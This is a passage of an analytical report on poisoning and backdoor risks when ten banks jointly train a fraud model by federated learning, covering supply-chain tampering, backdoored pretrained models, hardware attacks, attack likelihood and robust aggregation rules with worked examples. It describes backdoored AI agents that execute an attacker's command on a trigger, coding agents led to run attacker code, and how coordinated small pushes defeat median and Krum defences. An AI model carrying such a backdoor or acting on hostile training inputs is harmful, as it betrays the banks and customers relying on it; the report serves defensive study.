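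GradLock describes a dishonest federated server as one possible attacker, but its experiments cover only ordinary training, as do those of Li and colleagues. Federated averaging might protect the banks to some extent. If all ten banks hid records in the same parameters, the average would mix them, and someone who saw only the shared model might not be able to separate them. A server operator who could see each bank's update would not need to separate them.

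None of the three studies tested poisoning. But code that can secretly train a model to memorise records also has the access needed to teach it a backdoor, and Gong and colleagues cite earlier work in which malicious code added a backdoor without affecting the main task. If the same code ran at all ten banks, each would send an update containing the backdoor, even if its staff were honest and its data had not been tampered with.

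In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) analysed attacks in which the server alters the model it sends so that members' updates reveal more about their data. They concluded that these attacks are limited in practice and that basic monitoring can often detect them. They also designed a simple check that a member can run on each model before training it. However, Gong and colleagues' attack leaves the model looking normal, so a bank would also have to check the code.

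Machine-learning practitioners already routinely run other people's code. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, require users to run code that comes with the model. They also cite a study of five platforms that counted more than 45,000 repositories of models and code containing programs that run automatically. None of the platforms isolates these programs from the rest of the user's machine.

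Federated frameworks are developing similar stores. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that Flower has a hub for reusable tools, each with a version number. Version numbers help members confirm that they are all running the same program, but if someone has tampered with that version, every member runs the tampered program. Flower offers a log of who did what only as an enterprise feature, so a network on the free version might have less evidence when investigating a compromise.

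### The model everyone starts from

A network can save a great deal of training by starting from a model that someone else has already trained. If the publisher, or someone who got into the publisher's systems, has put a backdoor in that model, all ten banks receive it before the first round. The shared model after $T$ rounds is

$$w_T=w_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar{\Delta}_t$$

where $w_0$ is the starting model and $\bar{\Delta}_t$ is the average of the banks' updates in round $t$. A backdoor in the starting model is part of $w_0$. Every update can be honest, so a coordinator that examines only the updates will find nothing wrong.

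Whether the backdoor lasts depends on how much the training changes the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that later training quickly erased backdoors from the earliest rounds, but their model was still learning the basics and changing quickly in those rounds, whereas a pretrained model has already learned the basics. Some networks adjust only the pretrained model's last layer, as in the sketch-recognition experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, so the other layers stay exactly as the publisher left them.

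An attacker can compromise a model with a very small change. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how researchers added hidden behaviour to a capable AI agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a neural network. When a particular trigger appeared, the agent carried out the attacker's command. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the researchers did not have to retrain the model. An attacker with brief access to a stored model might therefore do as much damage as one who controlled its training.

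The same researchers found that the most advanced AI agents can detect this kind of tampering because the edited parameters look unusual. This could help networks that start from a public model, since the coordinator could have an agent examine the model once for all the members. This check would probably help less against a backdoor trained into the model gradually, which might not leave a few conspicuous parameters.

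Two days later, other Microsoft researchers warned that suppliers of training data and of saved models can cause coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, to execute an attacker's code (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026, *Trained to betray*). Even if a bank's fraud model came from a safe source, its engineers could use a compromised coding agent to prepare data or write the training program, and the agent could tamper with either.

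### Bought data

Banks may buy lists of suspicious accounts or labelled examples of fraud to supplement their own records. When several banks buy from the same vendor, the vendor's mistakes influence the shared model more than they would if the banks pooled their data, because nobody can see that the banks hold copies of the same records.

Suppose each of the ten banks has 40 correctly labelled cases of one type of fraud, again so alike that the model cannot distinguish them. A vendor falsely labels 60 more cases "legitimate" and sells them. The model learns the share of cases labelled "fraud", and every copy counts as a separate example.

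| Banks that buy the data | Correct labels | False labels | Fraud probability the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 60 | 87% |
| 5 | 400 | 300 | 57% |
| 7 | 400 | 420 | 49% |
| 10 | 400 | 600 | 40% |

If the banks block payments that score above 50%, the fraud gets through once seven banks have bought the data. If the banks could pool their records, they could remove the duplicates and count the 60 false labels only once. The model would then learn a probability of 87% however many banks had bought the data. Federated learning rules this out because the records never leave the banks.

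An honest vendor can cause the same damage by making a systematic mistake. A dishonest one would probably mislabel only one narrow type of fraud, since customers would complain about data that was wrong throughout.

### Hardware and the software beneath the model

A model in use is a set of numbers in a computer's memory. Anyone who controls the software beneath the training program can change those numbers without altering the program or the data. This software includes the operating system, the drivers for the graphics processors that do most of the calculation, and the firmware built into the hardware.

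In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated an attack of this type. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the attack made a chatbot give faulty and dangerous answers. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that an infrastructure compromise could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

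Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that Eclypsium considers the host machine the easiest target. The company also warns that a slight change could bias a model towards writing insecure code or choosing an unsafe library. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it may overstate their urgency, but NVIDIA's involvement makes the demonstration more credible.

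The demonstration attacked deployed models, so its effect on federated training can only be inferred. An attacker who altered a fraud model in memory at one bank after training would harm only that bank. If the attacker altered it during training, the bank's next update would pass the change on to the other nine banks, diluted by averaging. The same alteration on the server would reach all ten banks undiluted.

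Hardware attacks take more skill than planting a malicious Python package, and an attacker who already controls a bank's operating system has easier ways to poison an update. The main advantage of hardware attacks is that the bank's own security software may not detect them. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, also raises concerns about counterfeit chips and ways around the protections in server firmware. Attestation, which uses hardware to prove what software a machine is running, addresses some of these risks but depends on the hardware maker.

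### When the same part fails at every bank

An insider usually works at one bank, whereas a supplier can be present at all ten, which makes it much easier to hide an attack. Suppose an attacker wants to move one parameter of the shared model by 0.1 in each round. If $m$ of the $K$ banks run tampered software that adds the same push $b$ to their updates, and all the banks have equal weight, the model moves by

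$$\frac{m}{K}\,b$$

A single bank has to shift its update by 1.0 to get this result. Six banks each need a shift of about 0.17, and if all ten run the tampered software, 0.1 each is enough. Nobody would notice a change that small in a network where honest updates range from −2 to +4.

Keeping records over many rounds would not reveal the compromise either. Karimireddy and colleagues' method can expose one bank that keeps pushing the model in a different direction from the rest. But when all ten banks push the same way, there is no honest group to compare them with, and the push looks like something the model learned from their data.

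Compromising several banks at once through separate insiders would be much harder. The attacker would have to recruit or impersonate someone at each bank, and every attempt would risk discovery. With a tampered release, the attacker has to succeed only once, at the supplier, and the banks' own administrators then install it.

A supplier attack also has disadvantages for the attacker. The author of a general-purpose library may not know that a federated fraud model exists, let alone which parameters to change. This may be why the malicious Microsoft packages stole credentials, which are valuable almost anywhere. Whoever supplies the training code or the starting model knows far more about the target. Wide distribution also gives many people a chance to find the tampering, and one discovery can warn all the victims, as Freund's did.

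If the banks install a release at different times, a tampered version may reach fewer of them. An organisation that installed every new release of XZ Utils immediately would have received the hidden code, but waiting two months would have avoided it, because Freund discovered the code five weeks after its release. However, a bank that waited two months to install FLARE 2.7.2 would have spent those months with a known flaw in its Dashboard that an attacker could exploit without logging in.

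## How likely these attacks are in practice

Most poisoning experiments assume the attacker is already in the network. The researchers choose how many members are malicious and how often they take part, then measure the damage. This can show what an attacker at a bank could do, but not how often anyone would want to attack or be in a position to. Two research groups have argued that the usual assumptions exaggerate the danger. Their evidence is strong for networks of phones but much weaker for a network of ten banks.

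### What it costs to compromise enough phones

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues made the best-known sceptical case in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021). They objected that the leading attacks assumed control of up to 25% of members, and that defences assumed up to 50%. Google, where two of the four authors worked, runs one of the largest federated networks. Its phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones.

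Those phones would cost more than $6 billion at $25 each, the paper's estimate for a cheap device. The attacker would also have to break into their software, avoid Android's security checks and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. A team that could do all this could make money more directly through stolen logins, bank fraud or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore set realistic limits of 0.1% of members for attackers who only supply false data and 0.01% for those who alter updates, which is still 100,000 phones in a network of a billion.

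One study tested attacks meant to reduce a model's overall accuracy. In one test, 1,000 simulated members held the CIFAR-10 photographs, and in each of 1,000 rounds the server picked 25 members and averaged their updates. The model was 86.6% accurate without an attack, 85.1% when 0.1% of members used false labels, and 82.9% when 0.01% altered their updates. Since 0.01% of 1,000 is less than one member, the last figure presumably represents a larger network. With a simple limit on the size of updates, these attacks reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point.

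Shejwalkar and colleagues measured accuracy in a way that may make the results under plain averaging look better than they would be in use. They took the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so later damage did not count. If 0.01% of members are malicious and the server picks 25 members per round, it will pick an attacker only once in 400 rounds on average, and by then the model has probably learned a good deal. But they also report that under plain averaging, a single selected attacker who alters updates stops all further learning. The phones in this test were safe mainly because the server so rarely picked an attacker.

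According to the paper, it is more plausible that an insider at the app's developer would control 10% or more of the phones than that an outsider would hack that many devices. The researchers add that such an insider could probably control the server too, a case that most research on poisoning leaves out.

### The odds of being selected

In March 2026 Chen and colleagues extended this criticism to backdoors. They identified three gaps between research and practice: researchers give attackers too much power, test attacks on simple data and identical machines, and judge success by one number at the end of training. Two calculations support the first point.

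Many attacks need several malicious members in the same round. Suppose a network has 100 members and the server picks ten at random each time. If a share $p$ of the members is malicious, the chance that at least four of the ten are malicious is

$$P=1-\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{10}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{10-i}$$

The sum covers the cases with zero, one, two or three malicious members. The probability of having at least four in a round is 98.9% at $p=0.70$ and 99.1% at $p=0.71$. An attacker who wants to be 99% sure of this must therefore compromise 71 of the 100 members. The formula assumes independent picks, but a server would not pick the same member twice in a round. Allowing for this lowers the number to 69, which is just as unrealistic.

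The other calculation is for attacks lasting several rounds. A given member has a one in ten chance of being selected in each round, so the chance that the server selects it in five particular consecutive rounds is $0.1^5$, or 0.00001.

Both calculations assume a demanding attack, and a less demanding one may be enough. With ten compromised members out of 100, the server has a 67% chance of picking at least one of them in a given round and a 13% chance of doing so in five rounds in a row. Even a single compromised member would take part in about 50 of 500 rounds, and the model replacement attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one round.

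### Backdoors under more realistic conditions

Chen and colleagues built a test system called TFLlib to find out how much these assumptions matter. Each simulated network had 100 members, of whom 1% to 10% were malicious. In each round, the server picked ten members at random and combined their updates by plain averaging, with no defence against poisoning. In the "practical" version, members had uneven data, slow devices did less training and some updates never arrived. The "ideal" version removed most of these conditions.

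The researchers also averaged the backdoor's success rate over the final tenth of training, instead of using only the last round, and recorded how much the rate varied. They checked ordinary accuracy over the same rounds, because a backdoor that ruins the model is easy to notice.

Under ideal conditions, several attacks worked almost every time on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended heavily on the data.

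| Data | Backdoors under practical conditions |
|---|---|
| Photographs, film reviews and news articles | Several attacks still had high success rates |
| Hospital discharge records | The edge-case attack, which uses rare inputs, worked consistently, but three others were much weaker |
| Shopping records | Model replacement largely failed, and an attack shared among several members reached a high success rate but destroyed ordinary accuracy |

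Adding malicious members did not reliably make the attacks stronger. Some backdoors worked well on average, but their success varied greatly from round to round, especially on the photographs and the two sets of records.

The hospital and shopping records are the closest to a bank's data, since both are tables. Based on the results for those records, many published backdoor attacks would probably work less well on a fraud model than on images. The exception is attacks that target rare inputs, which a bank should worry about most because a criminal would want the model to overlook a rare kind of payment.

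The failure of model replacement is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues argue that a practical attacker should never scale up an update, because scaling hurts ordinary accuracy. Model replacement depends on scaling and would fail without it, but the paper does not list the scaling factors used in each attack.

TFLlib can also run attacks that aim to reduce the model's overall performance, but Chen and colleagues left those results out because they were incomplete. Their evidence that research overstates the risk therefore covers only backdoors, which they still consider a real threat.

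### When every bank takes part in every round

Random selection protects networks of phones, but ten banks do not have this protection because the coordinator uses all of them in every round.

| | 100 members, ten picked per round | Ten banks, all in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible share of malicious members | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that a given malicious member takes part in a round | 10% | 100% |
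| Chance that it takes part in five given rounds in a row | 0.001% | 100% |
| Rounds it takes part in, out of 500 | About 50 | 500 |
| Malicious members needed for a 99% chance of four in one round | 71 | 4 |

One bad bank in ten is at the top of the range that Chen and colleagues tested, and is 1,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed for altered updates. If the banks used plain averaging, an attacker could stop the model from learning, starting in the first round.

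Some of the criticism still applies to banks. Chen and colleagues object to attacks that require the honest members' updates from the current round, because an attacker who waited for the slowest member might miss the deadline. A bank does not normally see those updates, although it can estimate their total from the previous round.

The concern about unstable backdoors also applies, but how much it matters depends on how the banks use the model. A criminal cannot rely on a backdoor that comes and goes if the banks install a new version after every round. But if they train for a month and then use the final version for a year, the backdoor has to work only in that version.

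Slow devices and dropped connections matter much less among banks than among phones, since banks train on servers, but uneven data matters at least as much.

### Would anyone do this at a bank?

Shejwalkar and colleagues separately simulated a network of 50 organisations that trained on data from their users, a small share of whom supplied false data. Each malicious user could contribute up to 100 times as much data as an average user. Under plain averaging, the malicious users had no effect on accuracy, whether they were spread across the organisations or concentrated in a few.

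This is good evidence that a few dishonest customers cannot ruin a shared model. It shows little about employees, who may be able to relabel any of a bank's records. The test also covered only attacks on general accuracy. The same researchers note in an appendix that simple false labels can plant a backdoor even in a network with advanced defences.

They did not test altered updates in this setting because they considered the attack impractical. An attacker would have to break into a large company with professionally maintained software and stay there for a long time. Alternatively, several members would have to risk breaking their contracts by colluding, or one would have to risk prosecution by hacking. They argued that large data breaches do not show the attack is practical, because those intruders stay only briefly and steal information without changing the victim's systems.

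The argument is convincing when applied to a bank's managers, who have a lot to lose, and to outsiders who only want money, but less convincing for insiders and suppliers. An insider does not have to break in, and a contract between banks is unlikely to deter a worker who uses a false name. Some intruders do stay and alter systems. The North Korean worker at the Atlanta company changed its software more than a year after he was hired. Planting a backdoor may not require a long stay, since one round can be enough.

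McWeeney and co-authors have helped to run a prototype federated learning network that linked US cancer centres. They worry more about partner organisations than about malicious individuals, and call a malicious individual "a low-probability scenario". However, their experience comes from a research project in which a saboteur would have had little to gain. For projects with high-risk data, they still want the people who run the network and each site's machines to be "highly trusted and reviewed".

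Shejwalkar and colleagues consider partners too constrained by contracts to cheat. This does not contradict McWeeney, who only ranks partners above malicious individuals and does not estimate how often they cheat. A bank also has good reason to worry more about its partners than its own staff, even if everyone is equally honest. In a network of ten banks of similar size, the other nine employ nine tenths of the potential insiders, and the bank had no part in hiring them.

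### Is it safer to pool the data?

Some writers present federated learning as a security improvement. In *Decentralized Defense*, Filmore argues that it suits government agencies because it leaves fewer shared systems to attack. A guest article in VentureBeat adds that transferring data less often gives attackers fewer chances to intercept it. Filmore heads a consulting firm, and neither article tests the claim, but the reasoning is sound about data theft.

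Other writers argue that federated learning makes poisoning easier. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) describes federated systems as "particularly vulnerable" to it because developers cannot see the data or the training at each site. Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, also point to the risk of a dishonest server and the difficulty of tracing an attack. After an attack on pooled data, investigators may have the records' history and one set of training logs, but evidence from a federated network is harder to collect and check.

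These claims are compatible because they concern different harms.

| Event | If ten banks pool their records | If they use federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| A thief gets into one bank | The thief can take that bank's records | The same |
| A thief gets into the central server | The thief can take all ten banks' records | The thief gets the model and the updates, which may reveal some records |
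| One bank supplies false labels | Staff at the centre can inspect them | Nobody outside the bank can inspect them |
| One bank alters its update | This cannot happen, because banks send records instead of updates | The bank can change the shared model |
| Someone at the centre alters the model | All ten banks receive the altered model | The same |

Federated learning protects the records better than pooling them does, but pooling makes the model easier to protect. No study cited here has measured how often either arrangement fails. Many banks could not legally pool their records, so their alternative to federated learning is to train alone. A bank that trains alone does not have to trust other banks' staff, but it may still rely on the same software suppliers.

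### The risk across twenty members

A small risk at each member can add up to a large one for the network. Suppose 20 organisations train a model together, and each has a 2% chance per year that an attacker gains control of its training. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has published a reliable figure. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one member is compromised during the year is

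$$1-(1-0.02)^{20}\approx 33\%$$

The risk over three years would be about 70% if the yearly risk stays the same. With ten members instead of 20, the risk in one year would be 18%.

This is the chance that someone could poison the model, whether or not they try. An intruder may want only customer records or a ransom. If one intruder in 20 tried to change the model, each member's yearly risk of an attempted poisoning would be 0.1%, and the risk for the whole network would fall from 33% to about 2%. The likelihood of an attack therefore depends as much on attackers' motives as on the members' security, and there are no good data on how many intruders would try to poison the model.

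The calculation also assumes that compromises at different members are independent. A shared supplier breaks that assumption, because one tampered release can reach all 20 members at once. Shared hardware could have the same effect, since Geller reports that a compromise of any one component could let attackers change a model's parameters.

Suppose each member's total risk stays at about 2%, but some or all of it comes from one supplier that everyone uses.

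| Source of each member's 2% risk | At least one member compromised | All 20 compromised at once |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes only | 33% | Practically 0% |
| Half separate causes, half the shared supplier | 19% | 1% |
| The shared supplier only | 2% | 2% |

As more of the risk comes from the supplier, incidents become rarer but much worse, which matters for any defence that relies on an honest majority. The chance that more than half of the members are compromised in the same year is negligible if all the risk comes from separate causes, but about one in 100 if half of it comes from the supplier.

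A supplier would probably add to the members' own risks rather than replace part of them. If each member kept its separate 2% risk and the supplier added a further 1%, the chance of at least one compromise would rise only from 33% to 34%. That figure does not show the new 1% chance that every member is compromised at once.

Other links between members have a similar effect. The same staffing company may supply workers to several banks, and an attacker who finds a way into one bank can try it at the next.

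### The lack of reported attacks

No public report appears to describe an attacker poisoning the model of a named federated network in everyday use. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) covers healthcare, finance, connected devices and self-driving vehicles. Its abstract describes each example as drawing on documented incidents, academic research or industry reports, but it names no victim, so it is not evidence of a confirmed attack outside the laboratory.

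The lack of reported attacks is partly due to the small number of federated learning networks. Kuo and colleagues found that projects between organisations struggle with legal requirements, a lack of trust between competitors and a lack of awareness. One platform company told them that the people whose data a project would use often don't know what federated learning is. Organisations this new to federated learning may have no one checking for poisoned updates.

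How much the silence proves depends on how many attacks would become public. Let $p$ be the chance that an attacker poisons a given network in a year, and $d$ the chance that somebody notices the attack and reports it. The chance of hearing nothing in $N$ years of operation, added up over all networks, is

$$(1-pd)^N$$

Suppose 30 networks have each run for two years, so that $N$ is 60. These numbers are again only illustrative.

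| Networks poisoned each year | Attacks that become public | Chance of no reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 5% |
| 5% | One in ten | 74% |
| 50% | One in ten | 5% |

If every attack became public, the lack of reports would be fairly good evidence that fewer than 5% of networks are poisoned each year, but if only one in ten attacks did, it would rule out little except very widespread poisoning.

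Most attacks would probably never become public. A backdoor barely changes a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and no bank can inspect another's training. Even an attack on general accuracy can go unnoticed, as Shejwalkar and colleagues accept despite their scepticism. A bank that discovered an attack might keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers.

Attacks may also be genuinely rare. A criminal with access to a bank's systems can usually make money faster by stealing data or demanding a ransom than by waiting for a fraud model to change. Attacking shared models will become more attractive if they start to decide which payments go through at many banks. Many projects so far have been trials with little for a criminal to gain. Swift's trial, for example, used only artificial transactions, so a backdoor in that model would not have let any real fraud through.

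## What the coordinator can filter out of the updates

Most poisoning is hard to notice once it is in the model, so the coordinator has the best chance of stopping it while the ten updates are still separate and can be compared. Robust aggregation rules replace plain averaging at this stage.

The one-parameter fraud model can also be used to compare the main rules, this time with honest banks that disagree a little. Three send 0.8, three send 1.0 and three send 1.2, so their average is 1.0. The tenth bank sends −19.

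| Rule | Setting | Change to the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | None | −1.00 |
| Norm clipping | No update longer than 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Coordinate-wise median | None | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop one value at each end | 0.98 |
| Krum | Expect one bad member | 1.00 |
| FLTrust | The coordinator's own update is 0.9 | 0.90 |

All five alternatives cope with a lone −19. They rest on different assumptions, though, and some of these fail easily in a small network.

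### Clipping long updates

Norm clipping sets a limit, $M$, on the length of an update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The coordinator shrinks any longer update to that length before averaging:

$$\Delta_k'=\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\;\|\Delta_k\|/M)}$$

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) starts with a simpler rule that ignores updates longer than $M$. It then assumes that attackers know $M$ and keep their updates within it, in which case ignoring long updates works no better than shrinking them.

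With a limit of 1.5, the −19 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.75. The coordinator does not need to know how many banks are malicious, because each one can move the parameter by at most 0.15. But it does need a sensible limit. A limit of 20 would leave the −19 unchanged, while a limit of 0.5 would shrink the honest updates too, so the parameter would rise by only 0.4.

A real update has millions of entries, and clipping limits its total size by shrinking every entry by the same factor. An attacker can therefore concentrate the permitted change in the few parameters that a backdoor needs. This may explain why results vary so much. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping cut a backdoor's success rate on photographs from 90% to 26% without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked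 60% to 70% of the time.

Adding random noise after clipping helps further, and a tighter limit with a little noise brought the figure for photographs down to 16%. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that limits tight enough and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. With milder settings, the backdoor still worked when attackers made up 5% of a round's participants, which is half the share of one bank in ten.

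### Taking the middle value

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines them, in this notation, as

$$u_j=\operatorname{med}\{\Delta_{1,j},\dots,\Delta_{K,j}\},\qquad v_j=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)K}\sum_{x\in U_j}x$$

where $\Delta_{k,j}$ is member $k$'s value for parameter $j$. For the trimmed mean, $v_j$, the coordinator drops the largest and smallest share $\beta$ of the values and averages the rest, $U_j$.

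With ten banks, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth values in order, which are both 1.0 here. It would still be 1.0 if the tenth bank sent minus a million instead of −19. The trimmed mean with $\beta=0.1$ drops the −19 and one of the 1.2s, and the other eight values average 0.975.

The trimmed mean works only if the coordinator drops enough values, so the coordinator has to know roughly how many members are bad, as *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) points out. If a second bank sends −19 instead of 1.2, dropping one value at each end removes only one of the two −19s, and the result is −1.55. The median doesn't require the coordinator to know how many members are bad.

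Both rules have good guarantees when members' data are alike. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that if $K$ members hold $N$ examples each and a share $\alpha$ of them is malicious, the trimmed mean's error is of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{NK}}$$

which is about the best any rule can do. The median has an extra term of $1/N$ but needs weaker assumptions about the data. For ten banks with 200,000 transactions each and one attacker, the two terms are about 0.0002 and 0.0007, and the median's extra term is only 0.000005. These figures leave out constants, so they are useful only for comparing the terms.

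The guarantees weaken in large models. Each parameter gets its own median, so an attacker can shift every median slightly, and the small errors add up. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), assuming only that the honest updates have limited variance in every direction, the error of both rules can exceed the best achievable by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ parameters, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

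### Krum

Krum compares whole updates and picks one that has many close neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding members can defeat a rule that instead picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose eight banks send +1 and two colluding banks send −98 and −10. The average of all ten updates is −10. The average of a set of values always has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the coordinator picks the −10 update.

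Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates. If up to $f$ of the $K$ members may be bad, it gives each update the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $K-f-2$ updates closest to update $i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the change to the model. In the example from the start of this section, with $f=1$, each score covers the seven closest updates. A bank that sent 1.0 has two neighbours at distance zero and five at 0.2, for a score of 0.2. The −19 scores about 2,784.

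The proof depends on the number of neighbours. Each update has $f+1$ others outside its neighbourhood, and at least one of those must be honest. So if an honest update has a malicious neighbour, some other honest update is at least as far away as that neighbour. This let Blanchard and colleagues bound Krum's error using only the distances between honest updates.

Krum's guarantee also requires that the honest updates share one distribution and are not too noisy. Their standard deviation, taken over all parameters together, must be less than the length of the true update divided by

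$$\eta=\sqrt{2\left(K-f+\frac{f(K-f-2)+f^2(K-f-1)}{K-2f-2}\right)}$$

For ten banks, $\eta$ is 4.8 if one may be bad, so the noise must stay below 21% of the true update. If three may be bad, $\eta$ is 9.1 and the limit falls to 11%. The noise in the example is 16%, so the guarantee covers one bad bank but not three. Members can reduce the noise by computing each update from more examples. But as the model converges, the true update shrinks towards zero while much of the noise remains, so the guarantee eventually stops holding late in training, when an inserted backdoor is most likely to last.

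Krum wastes most of the honest work, since it uses only one of the ten updates in each round. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring ones instead. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a slightly adapted version that averages $q$ updates. Its result differs from the honest average by at most $\lambda$ times the largest distance between two honest updates, where

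$$\lambda=\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{K-f}{K-2f}}\right)\min\left\{1,\frac{K-q}{K-f}\right\}$$

With one bad bank in ten, $\lambda$ is 2.06 if the coordinator uses a single update and 0.23 if it averages nine. The honest banks in the example differ by at most 0.4, so averaging reduces the largest possible error from 0.82 to 0.09. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that the original Multi-Krum is robust, which previously had only experimental support. The paper's error bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum and are better in realistic cases.

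### Comparing updates with clean data

In *FLTrust* (2020), the coordinator collects a small, clean dataset of its own and computes an update from it, $\Delta_0$, in every round. It then gives each member a trust score, $t_k$, and combines the updates as follows:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\sum_k t_k}\sum_k t_k\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k,\qquad t_k=\max\bigl(0,\cos(\Delta_k,\Delta_0)\bigr)$$

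The cosine is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the one-parameter example, the tenth bank's update has a cosine of −1, and FLTrust gives it a score of 0. FLTrust rescales the other nine updates to the length of the coordinator's own, 0.9, so the parameter rises by 0.9.

FLTrust does not need an honest majority. The paper reports that even with a large fraction of malicious members who adapted to the defence, the model was as good as one trained with federated averaging and no attack.

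However, the coordinator's clean data have to resemble the members' data. Suppose a model has two parameters and the coordinator's update is (1, 0). A bank that sends (0.8, 0.6) gets a score of 0.8. A bank that sends (0, 1) because it has learned something the coordinator's data do not cover gets a score of 0, so the model learns nothing from that bank's update.

### How many bad banks are too many

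The rules tolerate different numbers of bad members.

| Rule | Condition for $f$ bad members among $K$ | Smallest network that tolerates one | Most it tolerates among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $K>2f$ | 3 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | $K>2f$, and the coordinator drops at least $f$ values at each end | 3 | 4 |
| Krum | $K>2f+2$ | 5 | 3 |
| Adapted Multi-Krum | $K>2f$ | 3 | 4 |
| Norm clipping | No fixed number, but each bad member adds to the harm | – | – |
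| FLTrust | No fixed number, but the coordinator needs clean data | – | – |

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) states Krum's condition as $K\ge 2f+3$, which is the same for whole numbers.

An attack that stays within these limits can still do harm. With four bad banks among ten, the median still lies between the lowest and highest honest values, but the attackers can push it to the bottom of that range. If the honest updates run from −2 to +4, as in an earlier example, they could make the parameter fall when the honest average would have raised it.

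A tampered library can easily compromise more banks than the limits allow. Suppose six of the ten banks install it, and it makes each send −1. The other four send honest updates of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2.

| Rule | Change to the parameter |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | −0.2 |
| Norm clipping at 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Median | −1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping four values at each end | −1.0 |
| Krum, expecting three bad members | −1.0 |
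| FLTrust, with an uncompromised coordinator | 0.9 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all do worse than plain averaging here. They treat the four honest banks' updates as outliers and discard them, which produces exactly the result the attacker wanted. Clipping does not help because no update is unusually large.

FLTrust still works in this example because its reference update does not come from the banks. But the coordinator probably runs the same framework and libraries as the members. If it also installs the tampered release, the reference update may point in the wrong direction, in which case FLTrust will give full trust to the six compromised banks and none to the honest ones.

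### Honest banks that look like attackers

Suppose nine banks have never seen a certain regional fraud and send an update of 0 for the parameter that would detect it. The tenth bank has seen many cases and honestly sends +3. Plain averaging raises the parameter by 0.3, and clipping updates at 1.5 halves that increase. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all leave the parameter unchanged, so with these filters the shared model never learns to detect the fraud, even though they are working as designed.

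A children's hospital in a network of general hospitals would have the same problem. In a network of thousands, several members will probably have similar patients and send similar updates. In a network of ten, a specialised member may be the only one of its kind, and a malicious member could send exactly the same numbers, so the coordinator could not tell the two apart from their updates alone.

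In their September 2026 survey, Raj and colleagues conclude that current detectors typically struggle to distinguish poisoning from honest differences in data. They also say that fixed settings, such as a preset clipping limit, are often unreliable. For future research, they suggest methods for investigating the cause of an unusual update and defences that adjust to how members normally behave.

Differences between honest members also make attacks easier to hide. In *FedGraM*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated 500 members with uneven data, some of whom sent harmful updates that resembled honest ones. With the trimmed mean, the model classified 65.6% of photographs correctly when 5% of members were malicious, but only 48.8% when 15% were. That 15% share of malicious members is far below the 50% that the trimmed mean can tolerate in theory.

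FedGraM, the paper's own method, kept accuracy at 72% to 74% in the same tests. The coordinator needs only one example of each class to measure how well each member's model tells the classes apart. It then discards the worst 30% of the models. In a network of ten banks with one attacker, it would discard three models every round, at least two of them from honest banks. A bank that sees few types of fraud might have its model discarded every time.

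*Privacy Preserving and Robust Aggregation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Non-IID Settings* (Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and Nocera, 2025) proposes a way to use members' specialities. The coordinator tests each member's model on every class to find the one it performs best on, then keeps the parameters that matter for that class at full strength and reduces the rest. Accuracy was 5% to 20% higher than with federated averaging and similar rules, and attacks succeeded much less often. The method should suit hospitals or banks with different specialities, but the experiments used images, and the coordinator needs test examples of every class.

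### A test with ten members

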